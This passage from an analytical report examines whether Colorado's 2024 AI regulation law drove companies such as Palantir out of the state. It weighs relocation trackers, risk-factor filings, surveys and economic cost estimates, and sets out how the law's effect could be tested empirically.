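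EPIC and its allies called the proposed rules a positive step but objected to provisions that businesses could use to evade their duties. EPIC's lawyer, Kara Williams, testified that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Business groups thought the same draft went beyond the statute. Both complaints can be right, because a rule can require a long list of data sources and still make it easy for an employer to argue that its software did not influence the decision.

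In early December 2026 the rules were still in draft, and the department had until January 1 to adopt a final version. The Colorado General Assembly gave the department only $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the law would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days of work a week.

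## Whether Palantir moved to Florida because of the law

Palantir Technologies is the best-known company that critics say the 2024 law drove out of Colorado. It sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. When it left in February 2026, it was the state's largest public company, worth around $300 billion. If the law had little to do with the move, Frizell's argument loses its most prominent example.

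### The announcement

Palantir announced the move in a one-sentence post on X on February 17, 2026: "We have moved our headquarters to Miami, Florida." It gave no reason. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Polis told reporters that day, "I was not notified," and asked to meet the company's executives. CBS News' *Palantir, controversial data company tied to ICE, CIA, multiple countries' militaries* (2026) reported that a spokesman for Denver Mayor Mike Johnston said the city had received no advance notice either. Palantir did not answer the outlet's questions.

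The new address is a suite in Aventura, a suburb about 17 miles north of downtown Miami. Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) identified it as a co-working location run by Industrious and suggested that Palantir might be moving in stages. Palantir did more than the executives who only threatened to leave Colorado, but a company can change its official address and rent shared offices at little cost, and Palantir has not said how many employees it moved.

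The silence was unusual for Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. In 2020, he explained on television why he was preparing to leave California, before he had chosen a new location. He blamed Silicon Valley's "increasing intolerance and monoculture" and guessed that the company would move to "something like Colorado", according to Axios' *Palantir CEO hits Silicon Valley "monoculture," may leave California* (2020).

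Neither Karp nor the company appears to have explained the 2026 move since. Palantir's executives did speak to Polis, but according to the Denver press, he publicly relayed only a headcount from them. The company filed its next quarterly report, Palantir's *Form 10-Q* (2026), from the Florida address on May 5, nine days before Polis signed the 2026 law, so it cannot show whether the repeal changed Palantir's view of Colorado.

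### The warning in the annual reports

Palantir published its annual report for 2025 on the day it announced the move. Like every large public company, Palantir has to warn investors there about risk factors, or anything that could seriously harm the business. Its list is very long and includes bribery, export controls, exchange rates and epidemics. It mentions the 2024 law in a passage about the cost of failing to comply with government rules.

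In that passage, Palantir says it expects the European Union's AI Act to impose "onerous obligations". It then tells investors that Colorado has passed a bill on "high-risk" AI systems that "mirrors language and several provisions" of the European act, and that many states, "notably California, Utah, and Texas", have enacted their own AI laws. Palantir also mentions voluntary AI safety commitments that governments have encouraged, some of which it has signed. It concludes that complying with such laws or commitments "may be difficult, onerous, and costly".

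Palantir does not mention its headquarters in the passage. Its conclusion covers all the rules it lists, including its own voluntary commitments. Moving to Florida could not free the company from the European act. The list also includes Texas, which Colorado executives often cite as the friendlier alternative.

Palantir had also been giving investors the same warning about Colorado, word for word, since autumn 2024. The Denver Gazette's *Palantir exit could deal $178M blow to Colorado economy* noted that the company had raised the Colorado law in its annual reports for both 2024 and 2025. Colorado was originally the only state in the passage. By February 2026, Palantir had added the sentence about the three other states and a remark that European officials were trying to delay parts of their act.

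Several people cited the warning as Palantir's explanation for leaving, but an unchanged sentence cannot serve as one. It also does not rule out that the law played a part in the move. Companies reuse this kind of text from year to year, and their lawyers write it mainly so that investors cannot complain later that they were not warned. A company that had decided to leave over the law might well have kept the old sentence.

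### How a warning became a stated reason

The simultaneous publication made the two events easy to connect. On the first day, The Real Deal's *Palantir moves HQ to Miami from Denver, boosting Magic City’s AI industry* (2026) described Palantir as leaving "ahead of state regulations" on AI and after protests in Denver. That order of events is accurate, but readers could easily assume that the regulations and protests caused the move.

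A week later, the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, published an estimate of what the departure would cost the state. Gamm and Summers (2026), in *The Economic Impacts of Palantir’s Departure from Denver*, wrote that Palantir had "cited proposed Colorado AI policy as a reason for its exit" in an investor filing. Their footnote cites a story by the Denver television station 9News, not the filing. The policy they called "proposed" had been signed into law by then.

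Vanessa Rutledge of the Independence Institute made a stronger claim in her Complete Colorado column, *Palantir's sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado*. She wrote that Palantir "made no bones about what prompted the move" and quoted the sentence about Colorado as proof. Her quotation is accurate but stops before the sentence about California, Utah and Texas. A reader of the column would think that Palantir had singled out Colorado to explain its move.

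Reporters were more careful. In March, Denver7's *Departure of Colorado’s largest public company Palantir could mean economic pain* described the filing as "signaling one possible reason" for the move. But it also said Palantir had called Colorado's law "onerous and costly", words the company had applied to the whole group of laws and commitments. The Denver Gazette attributed the causal claim to Kelly Caufield, the Common Sense Institute's executive director, who said that "mounting regulations" were "all a part of Palantir's decision". Nothing she told the newspaper indicated that she had learned this from Palantir.

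Some of Palantir's opponents on the left also gave the law partial credit for the move. Alendra Harris, an organizer with the Colorado AFL-CIO who had helped with the protests, told CBS News that no "one single thing" had driven Palantir away. She considered the protests a big factor and the AI law "another point of pressure". Business advocates wanted to show that the law did harm and activists wanted to show that their campaign had worked, so both had a reason to read their own explanation into Palantir's one-sentence announcement.

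### What a new address would have changed

Moving its headquarters did not free Palantir from the 2024 law, which also covered out-of-state companies. If Palantir had sold the scoring software in the hiring example, it would have owed the Denver employer the same documents whether it was based in Aventura or Denver. If it had used such software to screen its own job applicants, it would still have owed the same notices to applicants who lived in Colorado.

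To avoid the law completely, Palantir would have had to give up its Colorado customers and stop using covered software to make decisions about Colorado residents. Nothing suggests that it did either. In 2024, for instance, it had announced a data partnership with the University of Colorado's medical campus, and moving its headquarters would not by itself end that work. Whether the work involves decisions about individual patients is unclear. More than half of Palantir's 2025 revenue came from government contracts around the world, and much of that work probably had little to do with Coloradans' jobs, loans or housing.

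The timing also weakens the case that Palantir left to avoid the law's specific duties. By February 2026 the legislature had postponed them, and Polis's working group was a month away from releasing its draft. A company worried only about impact assessments could have waited to see whether they would still be required.

The best reply is that a company can move to express distrust of a state, even if the move doesn't free it from any legal obligations. Briefly's *Palantir's Florida move is more than just a change of address* says that a company that moves its headquarters is "making a statement - whether leadership spells it out or not". On this view, Palantir left because Colorado's legislature had copied parts of the European act and the company expected worse to follow. This is plausible because Karp had already moved the company once because he disliked the culture around it.

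This reply is weak because it would fit almost any grievance. J. J. Ament of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce called the move "a wakeup call" in Denver7's *Palantir, Colorado's largest public company, leaving for Florida*. He asked policymakers to lower costs and "stabilize our politics", and mentioned Colorado's falling competitiveness ranking. He did not mention the AI law in that statement, although his chamber had opposed it since 2024 and had good reason to bring it up.

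Palantir also had a more recent reason to dislike Colorado politics. Earlier in February 2026, activists publicized donations from the company or its employees to two Colorado Democrats, about $60,000 to Representative Jason Crow and about $52,000 to Senator John Hickenlooper. Both promised to give the money to immigrant-rights groups. Their response may have led Palantir to conclude that it was unwelcome in Colorado for reasons unrelated to algorithmic discrimination.

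### Protests

Palantir's contracts with U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) caused that embarrassment. The agency paid the company $30 million in 2025 to build ImmigrationOS, software for tracking people it wants to deport. Labor and immigrant groups rallied outside Palantir's Denver offices on January 23, 2026, and protesters returned on January 31, less than three weeks before the announcement. The protesters also objected to Palantir's work for the Israeli military.

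Palantir also listed protests among its risk factors, and it strengthened that warning in its 2025 report. According to the Miami Herald's *Anti-ICE protests were a ‘risk factor’ for tech firm that just moved*, the 2024 report mentioned public protests without connecting them to higher operating expenses or possible lawsuits. In the 2025 report, Palantir warned that activists had protested "at our properties" and that responding to the criticism could divert managers' attention and raise costs. If risk factors are evidence of motive, the protests are therefore a more convincing explanation for the move than the AI law, because Palantir did not change its warning about the law.

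Protesters had also targeted Palantir's Palo Alto offices over the same agency before the company left California, and they held a "farewell party" there when it moved out. Florida offers some protection from similar protests. A 2021 state law widened the definition of a riot and raised the penalties for some demonstrations that block traffic. The Herald found that the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law lists three Florida statutes that restrict protest and none in Colorado.

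Denver activists declared the headquarters move a victory, but it does not fully shield Palantir from protests if the company keeps an office in Denver, because demonstrators can still gather outside it.

Palantir moved its Denver offices from downtown to the Cherry Creek neighborhood in fall 2025, according to Westword's *Palantir May Be Gone, but Big Brother Is Still Watching Us*. It probably would not have done so if it had already decided to leave Colorado. If it made that decision in the winter, the AI law probably did not change its mind, because the law was by then about 18 months old and looked less threatening than it had in the spring. However, Palantir could have taken the new offices for staff it meant to keep in Denver while planning to move its executives.

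### Taxes, Thiel and employment law

Florida has no personal income tax, and Colorado's is a flat 4.4%. Palantir's five top executives earned a total of $29.7 million in 2024, so they would have owed Colorado about $1.3 million if all of it was taxable there. That is trivial next to the company's 2025 profit of $1.6 billion, but the executives pay the tax themselves, and they could owe far more in a year when they sold a lot of shares. Caufield also mentioned a proposal to replace Colorado's flat tax with a graduated one, which would presumably cost high earners more.

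However, moving the company would not lower the executives' personal taxes unless they also became Florida residents. Karp had bought a former monastery in Old Snowmass, Colorado, for $120 million in December 2025, two months before the announcement. He could own it and still live elsewhere for tax purposes, but the purchase suggests he had not given up on Colorado.

Peter Thiel, Palantir's cofounder and chairman, had announced in late 2025 that he was moving his investment firm, Thiel Capital, to Miami. The timing of Palantir's move fits his plans better than it fits the AI law. A chairman can influence where a company puts its headquarters, but no one has shown that Thiel influenced this move.

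Westword also passed on a suggestion from the news site The Lever that the move may have been related to non-compete agreements, which bar employees from leaving to work for a rival. According to Westword, Florida had just "weakened" its non-compete laws while Palantir was involved in several "messy cases". This would be a motive only if the change favored employers, who usually want these agreements to be enforceable. It would have favored them if Florida had weakened its limits on the agreements.

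These reasons can all be true. South Florida was attracting wealthy companies and founders long before Colorado passed an AI law. The hedge fund Citadel moved there from Chicago in 2022. The founders of Google and Meta recently bought homes in the region after a proposal in California to tax billionaires' wealth. The Real Deal's account of Palantir's arrival also lists a Hawaiian real estate firm, a Canadian waste company and a Danish retailer. Palantir did not cite the 2024 law, and no other company appears to have cited it when moving from Colorado to Florida.

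On this evidence, the protests and Thiel's move to Miami explain the date of Palantir's move better than the AI law does. The law may have added to a general dislike of Colorado, but only Palantir's executives could say how much.

### How many people worked there

Palantir had 4,429 full-time employees at the end of 2025, 28% of them outside the United States, but it does not report how many work in each state. Several other sources gave numbers for Colorado, and Fox Business' *AI giant Palantir moves its headquarters to Florida as tech company exodus* gave one of the highest.

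| Estimate | Where it came from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 87 | Unify, a software company, as cited by Gamm and Summers | Employees at the Denver office |
| 250 to 400 | Rutledge's own guess | Employees in Colorado |
| About 500 | Polis, who later said Palantir's executives had told him so | Employees in Colorado |
| Up to 600 | Polis on the day of the announcement | People working for Palantir "directly or indirectly" in Colorado |
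| About 600 | Fox Business | Workers at the Denver office |

The figures differ partly because people were counting different things. Polis's figure of 600 included indirect workers, who could be contractors, and Fox Business reported it as the headcount for one office. His figure of 500 is the best available because he attributed it to the company, though CBS News placed all 500 at the Denver office and The Denver Gazette placed them in the state as a whole. If 500 people worked in Colorado, they were about one in six of Palantir's American employees.

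The figure of 87 is hard to reconcile with that. Unify may have counted only part of the workforce, or most of the 500 may work from home or elsewhere in the state. Johnston's office told Denver7 that Palantir did not have a significant number of employees in Denver, which fits 87 better than 500. The number matters because the Common Sense Institute used it to calculate the cost of the departure.

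### The $178 million estimate

Gamm and Summers assumed that all 87 employees (The Denver Gazette rounded this to 90) would leave for Florida. To estimate the lost pay, they added the five executives' $29.7 million to the company's median salary of $229,912 for each of the other 82 employees, for a total of $48.6 million a year. They then entered the lost jobs and pay into REMI Tax-PI, a commercial model that simulates how a change in one industry affects the rest of a state's economy. When high-paid workers leave, for example, local shops lose customers, suppliers lose orders and governments lose tax revenue.

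The model's result was a loss of 724 jobs, $106 million in gross domestic product (GDP) and $178 million in economic output in any given year. The output figure made the headlines. It is larger because it adds up businesses' total sales, which counts a supplier's work both when the supplier sells it and again in the price of the customer's product. GDP avoids that double counting, so $106 million is the better measure of what the state's economy would lose.

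There is more reason to be cautious about the job figure, which implies that each departing Palantir employee supported more than seven other jobs in Colorado. Caufield attributed these other jobs to "vendors, other suppliers and key companies" that worked with Palantir, but the published calculation includes neither the names of those companies nor the amount Palantir spent with them.

The executives' pay probably inflates the result. Five people account for more than 60% of the lost payroll, and they raise the average for the 87 jobs to about $559,000. An executive who earns $6 million probably doesn't spend 26 times as much at local businesses as a colleague on the median salary. Executives are also often paid largely in shares, which they may hold for years. If the model treated this pay as ordinary wages, it overstated how much reached Colorado businesses.

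The headcount could instead make the institute's estimate too low. If Palantir moved all 500 employees that Polis described, the loss would be much larger than the institute's figure, which is why Gamm and Summers called 87 "the most modest estimate." But if Palantir moved only its address and a few executives, the loss would be far smaller. Gamm and Summers acknowledged that nobody yet knew how many jobs would leave, but their key findings state that the loss of Palantir's Colorado employees "will produce" the full effects.

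Rutledge estimated a similar payroll, $40 million to $65 million, but she assumed three to nearly five times as many employees, each paid $160,000 to $170,000. She put the lost state income tax at $1.8 million to nearly $3 million a year, again assuming that everyone left.

Gamm and Summers also estimated that 1,396 jobs would be lost if other companies followed Palantir and Colorado's professional, scientific and technical sector shrank by 0.1%. They called this scenario "strictly hypothetical" and did not estimate how likely it was or how much of any such decline the AI law would cause.

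## Whether the law cost Colorado companies and jobs

Frizell claimed that the 2024 law had driven away several companies, and Palantir is only one. People who say Colorado is losing businesses usually cite the 98 cases in the *2025 Relocations Tracker*, which the Colorado Chamber Foundation released in April 2026. The tracker names each organization, so readers can check whether any blamed the AI law.

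### What the 98 cases are

The foundation drew on news reports, press releases, layoff notices filed with the state, and companies' filings with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. It looked for organizations that had left Colorado since 2019, cut back there while growing elsewhere, or considered the state and chosen another. The list is incomplete because companies rarely announce that they are leaving, according to the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *New Report Tracks Colorado Company Relocations, Lost Opportunities to Other States*. The list ends in December 2025, so it does not include Palantir.

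| Year | Left completely | Kept a presence | Never came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| 2020 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 2021 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 2024 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 22 |
| 2025 | 10 | 15 | 2 | 27 |

The rows add up to 99 rather than 98 because AGC Biologics, a drug manufacturer, appears twice. It cut back in 2024 and closed its Colorado operations in 2025. If it is counted once, 54 organizations left completely, 32 kept a presence and 12 never came.

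Some reports wrongly described all 98 as departures. The Center Square's *Report says 98 businesses have left Colorado since 2019* did so in its headline and first sentence. Bzdek repeated a line from Caruso's assessment, which said that 98 companies "have relocated out of Colorado". Tucker-Smith was more careful and mentioned the failed attempts to attract companies.

Some of the listed departures were not moves to another state. Three health insurers stopped doing business in Colorado in 2023, and the foundation gives no destination for them. The Colorado Sun checked some of the cases and found that Leprino Foods, a Denver cheesemaker, had closed an old plant in California and shifted the work to Texas. Meyer Burger dropped its plan for a solar cell factory in Colorado Springs after a major customer went bankrupt, and closed its whole U.S. operation a year later. Techstars, a startup investor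 that Polis cofounded, moved its headquarters to New York in early 2024 but is now restarting its Boulder program.

The foundation links 13,607 jobs to the 98 cases. About 6,000 are at organizations that left Colorado completely. About 5,300 are at companies that kept a presence in the state, including 2,400 for Boom Supersonic's expansion in North Carolina. The other 2,300 or so are at organizations that never came to Colorado. The total could be higher, because the foundation had no job figure for about 30 entries.

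These numbers are small next to the state's economy. Colorado lost 11,700 jobs in 2025, its first annual decline since 2010 outside the pandemic. The foundation's entries for that year account for about 1,800 jobs, and several hundred of those were new positions in other states. Moves like these cannot explain most of the decline unless the foundation missed many of them.

### Timing and destinations

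The annual count fell from 14 in 2019 to 6 in 2022, then rose to 11 in 2023, 22 in 2024 and 27 in 2025. The increase therefore started before Rodriguez introduced the AI bill in April 2024. The foundation dates eight of the 2024 cases to January through April, two to May and eleven to June through December, and gives no month for one. That is an average of two a month from January through April and fewer than two in the seven months after Polis signed the law.

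In 2025, slightly more than two companies a month left Colorado completely or partly, about the same rate as in early 2024. Complete departures fell that year from 14 to 10, while partial moves rose from 6 to 15. If the law drove companies away, as Frizell said, complete departures should have increased.

The numbers are small, and some of the rise may come from how the foundation gathered its cases. News of a small company's move is easier to find after a few months than after six years. A company may also take a year or more to act on a decision to move, so some moves prompted by the law might not appear until 2026.

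Texas attracted 21 of the organizations, California 10, North Carolina and Arizona six each, and Florida five. Texas fits the complaint about regulation, at least by reputation, but California does not. Tucker-Smith called it "the place of their nightmares," referring to the Colorado founders who were complaining. Yet six of the ten California cases came after the AI law was signed, when California was also regulating AI.

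Texas and California are also the two most populous states, so they would probably attract many companies even if regulation made no difference. True Anomaly, a Colorado space company, told the press it chose Southern California for its mix of startup and aerospace experience. A company that wants engineers with particular skills may accept stricter rules to get them.

### The reasons companies gave

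None of the foundation's entries mentions the AI law. About two-thirds give no explanation or background at all. Six blame regulation, new laws or the business climate, and all six are from 2025:

- Three rural electricity suppliers with ties to Nebraska complained of regulatory costs and expected rate increases.
- Koelbel and Company, a Denver developer, blamed development rules. Its chief executive complained about the city of Denver's approval process, according to The Gazette's *Exit of corporate HQs cited in Colorado Chamber Foundation report* (2026).
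- Desert Harvest, which arrived in January and left in July, blamed new laws. A company representative said in a video that changed tax thresholds would have doubled its taxes, as Richard reported.
- Orion Edge, a defense technology company with 20 jobs, praised the "favorable business climate" in Tampa.

Orion Edge comes closest to supporting Frizell's claim, because its general complaint about the business climate could include the AI law. Five other companies on the 2025 list moved their headquarters because of mergers.

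The list includes at least two AI companies, Arturo and Veritone. Arturo analyzes images of property for insurers and moved its headquarters to Utah in December 2024, seven months after Polis signed the law. It is the most plausible example of a company the law drove out, because the law covered insurance decisions. But the foundation gives no reason for the move, and Arturo would still have had to comply if it supplied a covered system to insurers for decisions about Coloradans. Veritone moved its headquarters to California, so it is unlikely to have been seeking lighter AI rules.

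The state chamber wanted the AI law changed, so it had a strong incentive to publicize any company that blamed the law for leaving. When it published the list in April 2026, while the legislature was still in session, it could not point to any company that had. However, a company may keep quiet about why it left, particularly if it still has customers in Colorado.

### Headquarters, employers and regulations

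The chamber has other evidence that Colorado's business climate worsened. Its foundation used SEC filings to count public company headquarters and found that Colorado had gained 36 and lost 70 since 2022, including 9 gained and 29 lost in 2024. The state had 140 left in 2025, the fewest in at least seven years, according to Axios' *Colorado is losing companies to rival states, report finds*.

If the state started with about 174 public-company headquarters, it lost roughly a fifth of them in a few years. That is a serious decline, but many of the companies probably did not move. The tracker lists only 29 headquarters moves from 2022 through 2025, including moves by private companies and nonprofits. A public company can also drop out of such a count because a competitor buys it, it goes private or it fails.

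More than half of the net loss came in 2024, the year Colorado enacted its AI law. But companies had only seven months of that year left after the signing to decide and move. The same count for other states would help show how much of the loss was specific to Colorado.

The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Colorado Business Leaders Survey* (2025) measures companies' plans, not their actual moves. A polling firm interviewed 169 business leaders in November and December 2024, about six months after Polis signed the AI law, and asked where they expected to invest over the next year. Forty-three percent said in Colorado, 19% said both in and outside the state, 26% said outside it, up from 17% a year earlier, and 8% planned no investment.

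*A Survey of 169 Members of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce* (McFerron, 2025) covered only chamber members. They had chosen to join a group that campaigns for lighter regulation, so they may dislike regulation more than other employers do. Results from a survey this small can also shift by nearly nine percentage points by chance.

The respondents were unhappy with the state government, though. Asked an open question about the most important issue, 48% mentioned regulation. McFerron, the pollster, wrote that this was the greatest concern about regulation he had recorded in more than 50 such studies nationwide.

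When the pollster asked respondents which kind of regulation worried them most, 41% chose labor and employment rules such as paid leave, 32% chose environmental rules, and 8% chose data and customer privacy. The published results have no category for AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of the AI law when they chose labor or privacy rules. Only 5% said their company would not use AI, a lower share than the pollster usually finds elsewhere. Colorado employers were apparently not avoiding AI because of the law.

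The chamber also says that Colorado is the sixth most regulated state. The claim comes from *Colorado Regulatory Landscape 2025 Update*, by Diriker, O'Reilly and Piatselchyts, consultants the chamber hired. They counted words and phrases such as "shall" and "prohibited" in state rules and found more than 205,000 such restrictions in 2025, 2.4% more than a year earlier, though some of their 2025 figures are estimates.

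This method gives a rule about the size of a form the same weight as a ban on a product. California, New York and Texas have the three highest totals, so the two states that attracted the most Colorado companies both have more restrictions than Colorado.

The AI law probably added almost nothing to the consultants' total for Colorado. The Colorado Sun reports that some of their data came from George Mason University's searches of administrative codes, where agencies publish their rules. Weiser's department did not propose rules on AI decisions until August 2026, after the consultants had finished.

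Diriker and colleagues also calculated that a 10% rise in regulation in one year would mean 36,000 fewer jobs. They warned that this was a scenario, not a forecast. The increase in regulation they measured was about a quarter as large.

### The state's reply

Polis told The Wall Street Journal that "far more" companies were moving to Colorado than leaving, and that the state had 21 unicorns, or startups worth at least $1 billion, PYMNTS reported. His administration's main evidence is that 160 companies have chosen Colorado since 2019 with help from a tax credit for creating jobs. The administration projects that these companies will create 42,767 jobs.

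Comparing 160 arrivals with 98 losses would be misleading because the state counted successes, the chamber counted failures, and neither tried to count everything. The state's figure also consists of promised jobs, which companies do not always deliver. For instance, the state issued a press release about Desert Harvest's expansion to Colorado Springs, but the company later left for North Carolina.

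Raven Space Systems, one company the state mentioned to The Colorado Sun, moved its headquarters from Kansas City to Broomfield, Colorado, and plans to add 392 jobs. But another, RK Industries, had moved only from Denver to neighboring Aurora.

Economy-wide figures are mixed. New businesses filed 54,620 registrations in the first quarter of 2026, up 12.3% from a year earlier, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Quarterly Business & Economic Indicators* (2026). Over the previous twelve months, formal business dissolutions fell 10.5%. These figures are hard to reconcile with businesses leaving the state in general, but most of the new registrations were for limited liability companies, which can be as small as one consultant working from home.

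Employment was weaker, with 11,000 fewer jobs in January 2026 than a year earlier, a 0.4% decline that ranked Colorado 39th among the states. The information sector, which includes many software companies, had one of the largest percentage losses. The AI law may have contributed, but mining and manufacturing also did badly, and 26 other states lost jobs over the same period.

However, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Reports and Research* page shows an 11.9% increase in the state's job postings for the first quarter of 2026, the fifth-largest among the states.

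Colorado's technology industry was strong when the law passed. The state ranked fifth in venture capital funding in 2024 and 14th in AI-related job postings, with 15,583, according to the Common Sense Institute (2025). Technology also provided about a tenth of the state's jobs. These figures are a useful baseline, but they are too early to show whether the law did harm.

Rankings by the business network CNBC suggest that Colorado's business climate began to worsen before the AI law. The state had been in the top ten of CNBC's list of best states for business for 15 years until it fell to 11th in 2023. It dropped to 16th in 2024 and returned to 11th in 2025, when the AI law was still on the books.

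Business leaders' confidence also followed events other than the AI law. The University of Colorado's Leeds School of Business surveys them each quarter for its Leeds Business Confidence Index, on which 50 is neutral. The index rose from 46.7 to 50 for the first quarter of 2025, more than six months after Polis signed the law, according to *Business Sentiment Oscillating around Neutral* (2025).

The Leeds Business Confidence Index then fell to 31.9 for the next quarter, and *Business Sentiment Shows Optimism in Retreat* (Leeds Business Confidence Index, 2025) attributed most of the pessimism to uncertainty over new federal policies. The index rose only slightly, from 41.9 to 43.2, for the third quarter of 2026, just after the legislature replaced the AI law (Leeds Business Confidence Index, 2026). It covers the national economy as well as Colorado's, so a change in one state law might barely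 affect it.

### Estimates of what the law would have cost

Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) published the most detailed attempt to calculate the law's cost, *Unintended Costs*, on August 20, 2025, the day before the special session opened. They wrote it for the Common Sense Institute, which describes itself as "a leading voice for free enterprise". They used software from REMI, whose model the institute later used to estimate the cost of Palantir's departure. Their estimates range from 328 jobs to about 40,000, depending on the assumption.

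| Assumption | Basis for it | Fewer jobs in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in venture investment falls by 17% | Research on a European privacy law | 328 |
| Growth in venture investment falls by 39.6% | The same research | 764 |
| Human resources costs rise by about $99 million | A 10% increase in spending on technology | 1,480 |
| The technology sector adds 40% less to economic growth | The venture capital figure, applied to the whole sector | 30,359 |
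| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | The economists' own choice | About 40,000 |

In the smallest estimate, Young and colleagues expected Colorado's economy to grow by $28 billion in 2026 and venture investment to grow with it by $292 million. They assumed that the AI law would remove 17% of that new investment, or about $50 million, and used a model to estimate how many jobs the lost money would have supported.

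The 17% figure comes from a 2018 study of the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by the economists Jia, Jin and Wagman. According to Young and colleagues, the number of venture deals in Europe fell by at least 17% compared with the United States, and the average deal raised up to 39.6% less.

Young and colleagues assumed in their estimate of 30,359 jobs that the whole technology sector would add 40% less to the state's economic growth. They took that figure from the fall in the average size of venture deals in Europe. Applying it to the whole sector is a very large step, because many technology companies pay for their growth out of sales and have no venture investors.

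The largest estimate assumes that production costs would rise by 1% in finance, real estate, health care, education, insurance and legal services. Young and colleagues called this "highly conservative" and said that they had little data. But the institute itself quotes the research company Gartner as saying that businesses spend about 1.5% of their operating expenses on human resources, so the assumed increase is about two-thirds the size of a typical human resources budget.

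Impact assessments and notices alone probably wouldn't cost a hospital that much. The assumption would be more realistic if companies stopped using AI that was saving them money, but Young and colleagues did not estimate how many would. Colorado added 22,100 jobs in 2024, so the job losses in each of the two largest estimates would exceed a year's growth at that pace.

The study mostly leaves out the law's effects on consumers, including any benefit to people who would have gotten a job or a loan because a company found bias in its software. A full estimate of the law's cost would have to subtract that benefit.

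Estimates of the cost to the government are even more limited. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, put the cost of running the program at $5 million a year. The Colorado General Assembly's fiscal note (2024) gave no estimate of penalty revenue because the number of cases was unknown.

### What research on the GDPR can show

The European research comes closest to a real test because it compares investment under a new technology law with investment elsewhere. Young and colleagues also cite a study that found developers withdrew mobile apps after the GDPR took effect and the number of new apps fell by half.

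These findings support one part of Frizell's case. The GDPR also applies to American companies that serve customers in Europe, yet European startups lost investment compared with American ones. The same could have happened in Colorado, even though the 2024 law also covered companies in other states. A startup usually finds its first customers nearby, so a local law may affect a larger share of its business.

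However, the GDPR was a much bigger change than Colorado's law. It covers almost any organization that handles Europeans' personal data, in a market of hundreds of millions of people, and regulators can enforce it with large fines. Colorado's law covered a limited set of decisions in a state of about six million people. The GDPR research measured investment and app development, not whether companies moved.

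The European companies also had to obey the GDPR, whereas any harm in Colorado must have come from preparing for the 2024 law or expecting it. Those expectations were probably weak, given the early promise to revise the law and the later delays. A founder who gave the law only an even chance of surviving would have had less reason to leave than one already complying with it.

### How to test the claim

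Economists could test Frizell's claim by comparing AI companies in Colorado with those in similar states before and after May 2024. Ohio and Michigan ranked just above and just below Colorado in AI job postings, and Arizona and North Carolina compete with it for companies. None of the four had a broad AI law when Young and colleagues wrote. Texas, Utah and California would be poor comparisons because they had passed AI laws.

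Economists can estimate the law's effect on jobs by comparing the growth of AI job postings in Colorado and in other states, a method called difference-in-differences. If postings had grown at the same rate in Colorado and the comparison states until May 2024, then grew by 22% in Colorado and 30% in the other states over the next two years, the eight-point gap would be a first estimate of the effect. This method removes the influence of anything that affected all the states equally, such as interest rates or tariffs.

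Comparing Colorado companies with similar ones in other states would not remove the influence of Colorado's taxes, housing costs or labor rules. A second comparison, between companies within Colorado, would help separate those influences from the law's effect. Companies that make software for hiring, lending or insurance had duties under the law, while a company that uses AI to design aircraft parts mostly did not. If those duties hurt companies, the hiring, lending and insurance software makers should have fallen further behind their counterparts in other states than companies with few or no duties did.

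Frizell's argument about the message the law sent is harder to test this way. If founders took the law as a sign of hostility to technology in general, both groups of companies would have suffered, and the comparison inside Colorado would miss part of the harm. Investors' records might show whether funds began to turn down Colorado startups, or ask them to move, after Polis signed the law.

The May 2026 repeal offers a second chance to check whether the 2024 law held Colorado back. If it did, the gap should start to close. If the gap stays the same, other policies are the more likely cause, although the state's reputation may take years to recover. As of December 2026, only about seven months have passed, and the replacement law has not taken effect.

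With only one state to study, an unlucky year could look like the effect of a law. Researchers could check for this by running the same calculation for every other state, as if each had passed Colorado's law in May 2024. If many of them also showed a gap of eight points, Colorado's gap would be weak evidence that the law had an effect.

Most of the data exists to test whether Colorado lost companies and jobs because of the law. The Census Bureau publishes figures on new businesses that closely track Colorado's business registrations, and private companies collect data on job postings and venture deals. The hardest part would be deciding which companies the 2024 law covered, since Colorado founders and their lawyers often could not agree on that.
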